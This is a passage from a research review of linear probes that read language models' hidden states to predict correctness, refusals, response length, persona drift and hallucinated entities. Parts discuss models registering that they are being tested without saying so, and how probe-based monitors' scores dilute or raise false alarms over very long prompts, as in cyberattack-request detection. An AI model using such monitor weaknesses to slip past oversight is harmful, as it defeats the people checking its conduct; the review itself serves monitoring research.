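Here h is the hidden state at the end of a new question and m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means the question lies on the "right" side. The researchers computed the direction from trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to questions on other subjects. The models answered in their own words, without random sampling, but the answers were short, such as a country or a year.

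As a text-only baseline, they trained a classifier on an embedding of each question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models:

| Questions | Direction from trivia | Text-only baseline from trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
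| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Grade-school maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the baseline beat the direction in five of the six models. The baseline presumably learned which topics the models often got wrong, which was much less useful on other subjects. The direction transferred better, so the hidden states seem to contain a more general sign of whether the model can answer. When models replied "I don't know", which the prompt had not invited, those replies usually scored low on the direction, below wrong answers. Wrong answers with high scores often missed a birth year by only a few years. Both patterns fit the researchers' suggestion that the direction also measures confidence.

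The failure on word problems is evidence that the trivia direction does not carry over to them, but much weaker evidence that the hidden states lack the relevant information. Probes fitted and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on every dataset, and the directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another. Arithmetic itself isn't the obstacle, because the trivia direction worked well on simple sums.

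Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained linear probes on maths problems. With greedy decoding, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79 for two models that specialise in mathematics, and 0.68 for a small general model. So a linear probe can predict success at mathematics when it is trained on maths problems.

Programming is a harder test of open-endedness because programs can be long and many different programs can solve the same problem. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 444 programming tasks and ran its programs against each task's tests. A linear probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted which programs would pass with an AUROC of 0.88. A baseline using only prompt length reached 0.66, and the probe still reached 0.84 after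 Di Cicco removed everything in the hidden states that varied linearly with prompt length.

Prompt length is a weak baseline, though. On tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a linear model whose only input was which words appeared in the problem. For two small coding models, the word-based model scored about 0.85 and the probes about 0.90. They were predicting something slightly different (whether any of five attempts passed), but the narrow gap suggests that much of Di Cicco's result could come from the subject and phrasing of the tasks.

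Producing an answer adds information that probes could not read beforehand. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) gave five open models questions on facts, logic and mathematics. Before and after each answer, Kale asked the models how likely they were to succeed and fitted linear probes. Before the answer, the best probes already predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. Their AUROC was higher by 0.11 on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. After the answer, the probes' probabilities were better calibrated at most layers, meaning closer to the actual rates of success.

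Kale recovered much of the post-answer probe's gain in calibration from the pre-answer states, by training a linear predictor to match that probe's probabilities instead of right-or-wrong labels. Pre-answer probes trained on those labels may have done worse partly because the labels are coarse. A lucky guess and a well-known fact are both labeled "right", but the post-answer probe can assign them different probabilities.

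### Choices, refusals and formats

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested linear probes on several behaviours a monitor might look for. In one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether osteoclasts deposit bone or break it down, and it wrote two sentences about these cells before choosing an option. A linear probe at the end of the prompt, on the 18th of the model's 32 layers, predicted the model's choices with 88 per cent accuracy on one set of school science questions, where guessing would give 50. It did worse on other question sets.

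They then set a threshold so that the probe answered only when its predictions were likely to be at least 90 per cent accurate, and otherwise let the model write its explanation. Over 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65 per cent on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. In many of those datasets, though, the task was to identify the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. The input nearly determines the answer in such tasks, so a probe can predict the model's choice by classifying the input, no matter how long an explanation the model writes first.

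With the same method, they tried to predict refusals. Because the threshold aims for a fixed accuracy, the more informative number is how often the probe was confident enough to answer:

| Behaviour | Share of cases in which the probe made a prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 83% |
| Declining unanswerable questions (two datasets) | 44% and 15% |
| Breaking a required data format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
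| Giving a low-confidence answer | Typically about 4% |

The probe's refusal predictions were right over 90 per cent of the time. The model was instructed to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that detected malice in the prompt would predict most refusals. Whether an answer will break a data format depends more on how the model happens to write it, and the probe rarely made confident predictions about this.

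Ashok and May conclude that longer outputs are harder to predict, but the correlation between output length and the probe's accuracy was only −0.06, which is weak support. Their probes were also close to random at predicting whether the model would choose the wrong option, which seems to contradict the results on trivia.

Lucky guesses may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses between two options on the rest, getting 20 of those right. A probe that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would reach an AUROC of only 0.875 when predicting correctness, because it could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason. But 0.875 is far better than chance, so guessing cannot explain the whole disagreement.

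### Tone and character

A free-form reply also has a manner, which a right-or-wrong label does not capture. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced *persona vectors*, directions derived from descriptions of character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can use them to monitor a trait or to steer a model towards or away from it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends this work to 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. It computes a direction by taking a model's average hidden state when the model answers as its usual self and subtracting the average over the roles. Steering three models along this direction towards their usual selves made them less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with a role to play.

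The same study simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. A linear regression on an embedding of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the reply fell on this axis. One aspect of the reply's character was therefore quite predictable before the reply began in these open-ended conversations. But the regression used only the text of the message, so the result doesn't show that a probe at the end of the prompt would improve the prediction.

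Another experiment in *The Assistant Axis* compared the model's position on the axis during one reply with its behaviour in the next. The first message asked the model to play a role and answer a harmless question, and the second made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the model's usual persona along the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the axis leaves out much of what affects whether a reply is harmful. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the usual persona, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

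Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, probed for four mood directions, such as happy versus sad, at the token that opens each reply. Across eight models, the median correlation between readings at the start of consecutive replies was 0.50. When they replaced the user's next message with a request to rate the length of the last response, the reading moved by about three standard deviations, and its correlation with the reading in the original conversation was only 0.15. A reading taken just before a reply appears to depend heavily on the preceding message, even when that message has nothing to do with mood. These comparisons are between probe readings, so they don't show whether a reader would notice any difference in the text.

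A probe's score can be only very weakly related to a judge's score of the text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In six models, the probe's score at the end of the prompt had a rank correlation below 0.19 with a judge's score for how far the response expressed this recognition, which was close to the result for random directions. The correlation was also close to the random baseline when the researchers read the hidden state at the end of the finished response, so the weak link cannot be mainly due to the distance between the prompt and the text. It may instead arise because a model can register that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it.

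### From fixed answers to free text

The properties that remain most predictable as generation becomes more open-ended are those that the prompt largely settles and that many different responses would share. Examples are refusing a harmful request and succeeding at a programming task, where many different programs would be correct. Rough length probably belongs in this group too, although the evidence from Dong and colleagues comes from nonlinear probes and greedy decoding. The evidence that probes can predict specific content is much weaker. A final choice after a short explanation is often predictable, but much of that predictability comes from the question itself. A test with four animals in one-sentence continuations is not enough to show that probes can predict the content of a story.

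Properties that depend on what the model works out along the way are harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they kept the model and the questions the same and varied how long the model reasoned. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. On maths problems, they took the most common of five sampled answers and predicted whether it would be right:

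| Reasoning effort | Answers right | Linear probe (AUROC) | Nonlinear probe | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The nonlinear probe's recovery at high effort suggests that the information is still present but that a linear probe cannot read it. A second experiment, on a different set of competition questions, gives evidence against this, because the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one. The target was the share of the five answers that were right. Between low and high effort, the linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and the nonlinear probe's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. The high-effort scores in the table are also uncertain, because the maths results average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 questions, and the model got just two of those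 wrong at high effort.

At every level of reasoning effort, a linear probe could predict from the hidden states how difficult people found the competition questions about equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84. But as effort increased, difficulty for people became a poorer guide to whether the model would succeed. The text-only baseline's score for predicting success fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and the linear probe's score fell too, so some of the decline probably has nothing to do with how the model encodes its chance of success. Longer reasoning lets the model solve many of the problems that look hard from the prompt, and the remaining errors are harder to predict from the question by any method.

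## How well could any probe do when one prompt allows many responses?

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for a story about a lighthouse, using the same prompt, and the stories range from 300 to 900 words. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same every time, because the model computes them before the first token is sampled. A probe on those states must therefore predict the same length for all ten stories, and most of its predictions will be wrong even if it recovers all the information about length that the states contain.

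The ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach despite this randomness. Without knowing the ceiling, we can't tell whether a low score on an open-ended task is due to the probe or to the randomness. Studies that use greedy decoding, like that of Dong and colleagues, avoid this problem.

### Variation between and within prompts

Suppose one prompt leads to a response of 90 or 110 words, with equal probability, and another leads to 190 or 210. The two averages, 100 and 200, are each 50 words from the overall average, so the variance between prompts is 50² = 2,500. Each response is 10 words from its prompt's average, so the variance within a prompt is 10² = 100. The total variance is the sum, 2,600.

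If a probe predicts a length f for some prompt, its average squared error on that prompt is:

variance within the prompt + (prompt's average length − f)²

The probe can affect only the second term, which is zero when f equals the prompt's average. Even a perfect predictor is left with the variance within the prompt. The largest share of the total variance that it can explain is therefore:

ceiling = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt)

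In the example, this is 2,500 / 2,600, or about 0.96. The same limit applies to a linear probe, a large neural network and a person reading the prompt.

Now compare two invented tasks, each with a total variance of 100:

| | Constrained task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between prompts | 60 | 20 |
| Average variance within a prompt | 40 | 80 |
| Ceiling | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Share of variance the probe explains | 0.45 | 0.15 |
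| Normalised score (probe's share divided by ceiling) | 75% | 75% |

The probe scores 0.45 on the constrained task and 0.15 on the open-ended one, but on both it captures three quarters of what anyone could predict from the prompt. The lower score is therefore not evidence that the probe has failed.

Estimating the ceiling requires several responses to each prompt, and using only a few biases the estimate. An average over ten responses still contains sampling noise, which makes the prompts look more different from one another than they are. In the open-ended task, the variance between ten-response averages would be about 28 instead of 20, because it includes a tenth of the within-prompt variance. Unless the researcher subtracts this excess, the estimated ceiling will be too high and the probe will look worse than it is.

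The ceiling on probe performance also depends on the set of prompts and the sampling method. Adding requests for the capital of Peru to a set of story prompts would raise the ceiling for predicting length, because the two kinds of prompt have such different average response lengths, but it would not make the length of any individual story easier to predict.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the answer is right, each prompt has some probability of "yes", and no predictor can do better than one that outputs that probability. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the other half. If we draw a random "yes" response and a random "no" response, this predictor will rank them correctly in 81 per cent of cases, tie them in 18 per cent because both come from the same kind of prompt, and rank them backwards in 1 per cent. Ties count as half, so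 the best possible AUROC is 0.90. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the best possible AUROC is 0.60.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a fair normalised score measures both numbers from there:

(probe's AUROC − 0.5) / (ceiling − 0.5)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on the first set of prompts and 0.575 on the second would score 75 per cent on both.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools. One agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scored each run by its task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within each task, because all ten runs of a task had the same score.

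An AUROC over many tasks can therefore be high even if the predictor has no idea which run of a given task will fail. It is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, w was always below 0.07 per cent (counting each combination of model and task separately where there were several models). Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that w is zero in the common design with one response per question. Question difficulty could account for all of the AUROC in such a study, however high it is.

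The gap between the two kinds of comparison can be large. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests how well a certainty measure computed from a model's logits separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure's AUROC was 0.80 for pairs of answers to different questions and 0.58 for pairs of answers to the same question. The overall AUROC was also 0.80, because about 99 per cent of the pairs involved different questions.

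Linear probes on agents' hidden states did even worse within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used records of two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. They fitted probes to the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models. For one model, they could rule out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

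These hidden states came after the run had begun, so they could reflect some of the random choices that made one run differ from another. A score above 0.5 was therefore possible in principle. We don't know how high it could have been, because the researchers did not restart runs from those points to measure how much of the outcome was already determined. In a separate set of runs by Llama 3 models, predictors based on visible features such as message lengths and error counts improved from a within-task AUROC of 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. This fits the idea that there is often little early in a run that predicts its outcome.

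### Predicting the length of a response

The most direct comparison between a linear probe and its ceiling comes from Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*. They sampled responses from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fitted linear probes to predict each response's length from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The probes used the states from all layers at once. As a baseline, the researchers used the best single guess, the one number that gives the lowest average error if it is the prediction for every response. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with errors in tokens:

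| Task | Error of best single guess | Error of linear probe | Ratio | Test responses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count down from a given number | 150.18 | 5.27 | 0.04 | 0% |
| Count up to a given number | 150.17 | 29.73 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Grade-school maths | 58.66 | 42.29 | 0.72 | 0.45% |
| Competition maths | 166.32 | 115.29 | 0.69 | 16% |
| Multiple choice with reasoning | 204.21 | 117.19 | 0.57 | 14% |
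| Long reasoning problems | 212.24 | 141.65 | 0.67 | 31% |
| Trivia | 57.86 | 44.20 | 0.76 | not recorded |

In the two counting tasks, the prompt fixes the length of the response, so a probe could predict it almost perfectly. The probe came close to that when the model counted down. But the training and test sets both covered every number from 0 to 300, so the test repeated prompts from training, and the error might be larger on new numbers. The error was higher when the model counted up, and sampling can't explain that unless the model often miscounts.

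On the five natural-language tasks, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 of the baseline's across the three models. Part of the apparent sharp decline in performance from the countdown task is unavoidable, because the same question in these tasks can lead to answers of different lengths.

To measure this, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each of the 1,319 grade-school maths problems in the test set ten more times. They score guesses by absolute error, which is lowest on average when the guess is the median length. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for this. Raising the guess by one token adds a token of error for every response no longer than the old guess and removes a token of error for every longer one. Raising the guess therefore reduces the total error until half of the responses are no longer than the guess.

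On average, each of the ten answers was 34.78 tokens from the median of the other nine. If we take this as the lowest error that any reader of the prompt could reach, the probe achieved

(58.66 − 42.29) / (58.66 − 34.78) = 69 per cent

of the possible improvement over the best single guess. A text-only baseline that used the prompt's length and its words achieved 34 per cent.

The true minimum is probably a little lower than 34.78 tokens, because a median of nine answers is a noisy estimate. The average distance from the median of all ten answers was 30.0 tokens, but this is too low because each answer helps to set the median it is compared with. Using 30.0 as the minimum lowers the probe's share to 57 per cent. With either figure, a linear probe recovered more than half of what could be known about the length, and its ratio of 0.72 is fairly good given that the best possible ratio is between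 about 0.51 and 0.59.

Merzouk and colleagues estimated the ceiling for only this one task and model. Without ceilings for the others, we can't tell from the table whether the probe does worse relative to the ceiling on the longer tasks.

The longer tasks also have a selection problem. The researchers stopped every response at 1,024 tokens and dropped those that had not finished, since their full length was unknown. On the long reasoning problems, this removed 37.5 per cent of Llama's training responses and 31 per cent of its test responses. The results therefore cover only responses that finished within the limit, and do not show whether a probe could predict that a response would exceed it.

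### Is chat harder to predict than maths?

Wang and colleagues covered more open-ended requests, although their predictor was a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For a typical prompt, response lengths differed from the median by an average of 11.5 to 18.2 per cent, depending on the model and task. Some prompts produced occasional very long responses. In six examples the researchers picked out, the longest response was 2 to 4 times the median length.

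They then trained the network to predict length from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and scored it against each prompt's median instead of a single response. This removes most of the sampling noise from the target, so a perfect predictor would have an error close to zero. The share of the baseline's error that the network eliminated is therefore roughly its normalised score. The baseline here is the median length in the training data:

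| Task | Baseline error, Qwen | Network's error, Qwen | Share eliminated, Qwen | Share eliminated, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 59.6 | 30.4 | 49% | 39% |
| Short programs | 56.4 | 31.8 | 44% | 30% |
| Questions about long documents | 146.1 | 51.4 | 65% | 61% |
| Chat | 264.9 | 113.6 | 57% | 56% |

Relative to what was possible, the network did better on chat than on maths or programming in both models. Wang and colleagues call chat the hardest of the four tasks because the error is largest there, and they attribute that error to the uncertainty of open-ended conversation. But taking the median of 16 responses already removes most of that uncertainty.

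This is some of the best evidence that moving to open-ended requests need not make predictions about the whole response less accurate. However, it concerns only length, and chat requests vary much more than maths problems from one textbook-like collection. They range from quick questions to essays, so a predictor can eliminate a lot of error just by telling these apart.

### Updating the estimate during a response

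Each random choice the model makes becomes part of the text, so a predictor that uses the response so far can be more accurate than one that uses only the prompt. To test whether linear probes benefit, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a second probe that estimates the number of tokens remaining from the hidden states at any position in the response.

They compared the new probe with a countdown, which takes the first probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for every token written. On grade-school maths with Llama, the average error over all positions was 44.0 tokens for the countdown and 36.6 for the new probe. The new probe was better by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and task, about equal in two, and worse in five.

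The text so far contains everything the countdown uses (the prompt and the number of tokens already written), so an ideal predictor would never do worse than the countdown. The five losses, two of them on the long reasoning problems, must therefore be due to the probe or the hidden states it uses, not the ceiling.

The mid-response probes also transferred between tasks in only one direction. Merzouk and colleagues applied each probe unchanged to other tasks and checked whether it beat the best single guess for the new task. Probes from natural-language tasks did so in 29 of 44 cases. Probes from the counting tasks did so in 2 of 28, both times on the other counting task. In the counting tasks, response length depends on one number in the prompt, so a probe can succeed with any direction in the model's activations that tracks that number, even if that direction is unrelated to length in other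 tasks. A good score on a task where near-perfect prediction is possible was therefore a poor guide to how well the same probe would do on varied text without retraining.

A good estimate of the remaining length should rise when the model does something that makes a longer response likely, such as rechecking its solution. In 1,287 maths answers by Qwen3-4B, the token "Wait" appeared 55 times. The estimate rose by 73 tokens on average at these points, and fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere. In one example, it rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

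The jump may only reflect a fixed amount that the probe learned to add at every "Wait", since long remainders tend to follow that token in the training data. The comparison points were at similar positions and in answers with similar errors, but they can't rule this out because they had different tokens. Of the 55 cases, 53 were also in the quarter of answers where the probe was least accurate.

Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama along the probe's direction as it solved maths problems. At layer 24, steering one way shortened the average answer from 227 to 155 tokens, and steering the other way lengthened it to 283. The effect was erratic at layers 8 and 16. At layer 16, a moderate push towards longer answers made 67 per cent of answers reach the 1,024-token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range of steering strengths after looking at the results, and did not try random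 directions for comparison. The experiment shows that steering along this direction can change answer length, but not that the model normally uses the direction to control length.

### Where responses diverge

Even when a prompt allows many responses, the model's hidden states might encode how likely each one is. Researchers could then train a probe to predict, for example, a 60 per cent chance of "A" and a 40 per cent chance of "B" instead of a single outcome.

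To test this, researchers need to know how the probabilities change as the model writes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured this in GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They started with one response from greedy decoding. At each token, they substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5 per cent and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the final answers by the probability of the token that led to them, which gave an outcome distribution for every position in the response.

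One question required GPT-3.5 to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens of its reasoning, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The next token was "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and from there almost every continuation ended with the wrong actress. Before that token, any probe could at best have estimated the probability of each answer.

The researchers looked for such sudden changes in about 30 examples of each of seven tasks. They found at least one in 63 per cent of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43 per cent of responses to general-knowledge and science questions, and none of the responses to a simple coin-flip puzzle. Stories had the second-lowest rate, 7 per cent, or about two stories. We can learn little about creative writing from this, because the model had to finish each story with one of two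 supplied endings.

Thirty continuations are too few to measure small changes. If the true probability of an answer is 50 per cent, an estimate from 30 samples will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, so it will fluctuate from token to token even if the true probability stays the same. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 samples for each alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, with two models of 8 billion parameters. Most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving long stretches in which the probabilities were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few abrupt changes.

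If this pattern holds for longer and freer text, the ceiling may barely move for a hundred tokens and then jump at a single token, so we shouldn't expect it to rise steadily as a response unfolds. Averaging probe scores over all positions would hide such a jump.

### Can a probe predict the odds?

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, fitted linear probes to predict these outcome distributions from the hidden state at each token. They used Llama-3.2 3B and ten algebra word problems with multiple-choice answers. As a comparison, they had a second model, Gemma-2 2B, process the same text and fitted probes to its hidden states. Gemma's states reflect what the text says but have no access to Llama's internal computation. The measure of error is the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones:

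| Predictor | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| Certainty in the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Linear probe on Gemma's hidden states | 0.19 |
| Linear probe on Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

Both probes predicted the odds well, and the one trained on Llama's own states did better. But the test tokens came from the same ten responses as the training tokens. Since the odds hardly change over long stretches, a probe could do well by identifying which response a token belongs to and predicting the odds found at nearby training tokens. Testing on whole responses left out of training would rule this out. Llama's advantage over Gemma is harder to explain this way, but Gemma is smaller and may simply represent the text less well.

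Zur and colleagues also tried to steer Llama towards a chosen answer at different points in its reasoning. In a problem about the sale of a book, steering towards the right answer, a profit, often worked before the model wrote "loss" and almost never worked afterwards. Across the token positions in this one response, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached the right answer without steering (both on a logarithmic scale). This suggests that interventions work best while more than one outcome is still possible.

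In a larger experiment, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, tried to predict how often a model would repeat its answer if it ran again. They sampled ten responses from OLMo-3-7B-Think to each of 4,500 problems in logic, fact-checking and mathematics. Their predictor was a copy of OLMo, which they retrained to take one complete response and estimate the share of the other responses with the same answer. They also tested several variants, and two much larger models that had no training for the task:

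| Predictor | Rank correlation with actual consistency |
|---|---|
| Retrained copy of OLMo | 0.57 |
| Same, but without the reasoning | 0.32 |
| Same, but with the prompt alone | 0.35 |
| Original OLMo, with training only for a small network on its hidden states | 0.48 |
| Network of OLMo's design, trained from random weights | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 reading the response | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the response | 0.31 |

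The method in the fourth row is the closest to a probe, although it is nonlinear and combines hidden states from the whole response. It did much better than the two large models, but no better than the network trained from random weights, which learned the task from the text of OLMo's responses alone. The hidden states clearly contain information about how consistent the answer is, but a network trained on enough of OLMo's responses can also get such information from the text.

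The first two rows also show why a probe can score far below its ceiling. The chance of getting the same answer again depends only on the model, the prompt and the answer, so leaving out one run's reasoning doesn't lower the ceiling. Yet without the reasoning, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Working out that chance apparently takes computation that the model does only as it reasons, so a predictor can fall well short of the ceiling at the end of the prompt even when sampling isn't the cause.

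## Do probes fitted on short answers work on long texts?

A one-line answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, so one label fits it. A page about a court case might name the right judge but also a witness who never existed. Labeling the whole page "wrong" doesn't identify which of its several hundred tokens are wrong, and most of them are fine. A probe for long text therefore needs labels for parts of the text or a rule for combining its scores across positions, and often both.

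Most research on probes and long text uses hidden states from text that already exists. Good results therefore show that probes can still extract information from long text, but they don't show that probes could have predicted that text from the prompt.

### Invented details in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They asked models for answers full of specifics, on topics such as virology, famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and other entities in each answer, looked them up with web search, and labelled each one supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, and gave each token in an entity that entity's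 label.

The labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unaltered entities.

The probe scores every token, using activations from a layer near the end of the model. Its training has to allow for entities that are only partly wrong, such as "born in 2002", where the error may lie only in the final digits. Early in training, the probe is therefore trained to give a high score to every token of a hallucinated entity, but by the end it only has to give one to at least one token. At test time, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

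Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten continuations from just before the entity and measured how much their meanings differed. The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models, with the best of the three measures in each case:

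| Test | Best uncertainty measure, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | Best uncertainty measure, 70B | Linear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| Trivia | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| Maths solutions | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probes' lead is much larger on long answers than on trivia, where entropy beat the linear probe in the smaller model. Training did not include the medical or maths prompts. Uncertainty is probably less informative in long text because a paragraph can continue in many ways, so a token can be improbable without being false.

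The comparison with semantic entropy is a little uneven, because that measure depends only on the text before the entity. If a model is equally likely to write "1941" and "1942", its semantic entropy is the same whichever year it writes. The probe uses the hidden states of the year itself, so its score can differ between the two.

Both linear probes scored lower on long factual answers than on trivia, but length may not be the main reason. The trivia test included only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, which removes most lucky guesses. The trivia labels also came from known answers. If the labels on long answers contained random errors at the rates found in the Wikipedia test, even a detector that classified every entity correctly could not score above 0.83 against them. The linear probes scored higher than that, so either the labels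 on real answers are more accurate or the probes partly learned to reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

The researchers also trained small adjustments to the language model's weights along with the probe. This raised the AUROC on long factual answers to 0.905 for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the detector then reads the hidden states of an altered model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of supported entities, this detector caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated ones, compared with 65 per cent for the linear probe alone.

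### Training on one length and testing on the other

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, so it would be useful if a probe fitted on trivia also worked on long answers. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Training on more trivia improved them, but they still did worse at every training-set size. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia.

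A loss of 0.10 is serious here. If the probe trained on long texts scores about 0.85, as in the table, the one trained on trivia scores around 0.75, which is about the same as perplexity, a measure that needs no training.

The asymmetry may be due more to the variety of the training data than to the length of the answers. A trivia answer contains one labelled entity, always in the same role, while a long answer contains many, including dates, page numbers and court cases, in all sorts of sentences. The training data for a long-answer probe therefore probably includes something like a trivia answer. Long-answer probes also get more labelled entities than short-answer probes trained on the same number of examples.

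Moving a probe between datasets can lower its performance this much even when both contain the same general kind of task. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) fitted probes to detect hallucinated answers on two financial question-answering benchmarks, using three model families. Training on one benchmark and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to ask for the same facts in short and long answers and label both the same way.

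### Combining the scores of many tokens

Obeso and colleagues could give each entity its own score. A monitor that has to decide whether to block a whole response needs one score for all of it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways to get one from the scores s₁ to sₙ at the n tokens of a text:

- last token: sₙ
- mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- maximum: the largest of s₁ to sₙ
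- best window: the highest average over any T tokens in a row
- softmax: an average in which token i has a weight proportional to e^(sᵢ), so high scores count for more

A learned attention probe also takes a weighted average, but it computes the weights with a second set of trained parameters, so it can learn which tokens to rely on. With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average hidden state, but this equivalence doesn't hold for the maximum.

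Suppose a probe for false statements gives high scores to suspicious tokens. An eight-token text with one false date scores 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0. Another text contains nothing false, but its vague wording earns a score of 2 at every token:

| Text | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Best window of two | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false date, 8 tokens | 0 | 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 5.90 |
| Vague but true, 8 tokens | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
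| One false date, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0.0015 | 6 | 3 | 0.55 |

The mean ranks the vague text as more suspicious than the short text with the false date, and the maximum ranks the text with the false date higher. When the text with the false date grows to 4,000 tokens, its mean falls almost to zero. Softmax weighting, which worked well on eight tokens, now also ranks the vague text higher, because the other 3,999 tokens together outweigh the date, even though its weight is still about 400 times that of any one of them.

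The maximum doesn't shrink as a text gets longer, but it causes more false alarms. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the alarm, and tokens are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens sets it off about 1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with their probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. For the long tests, they inserted an attack request before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts, which paired ordinary coding requests with similar code, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

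| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
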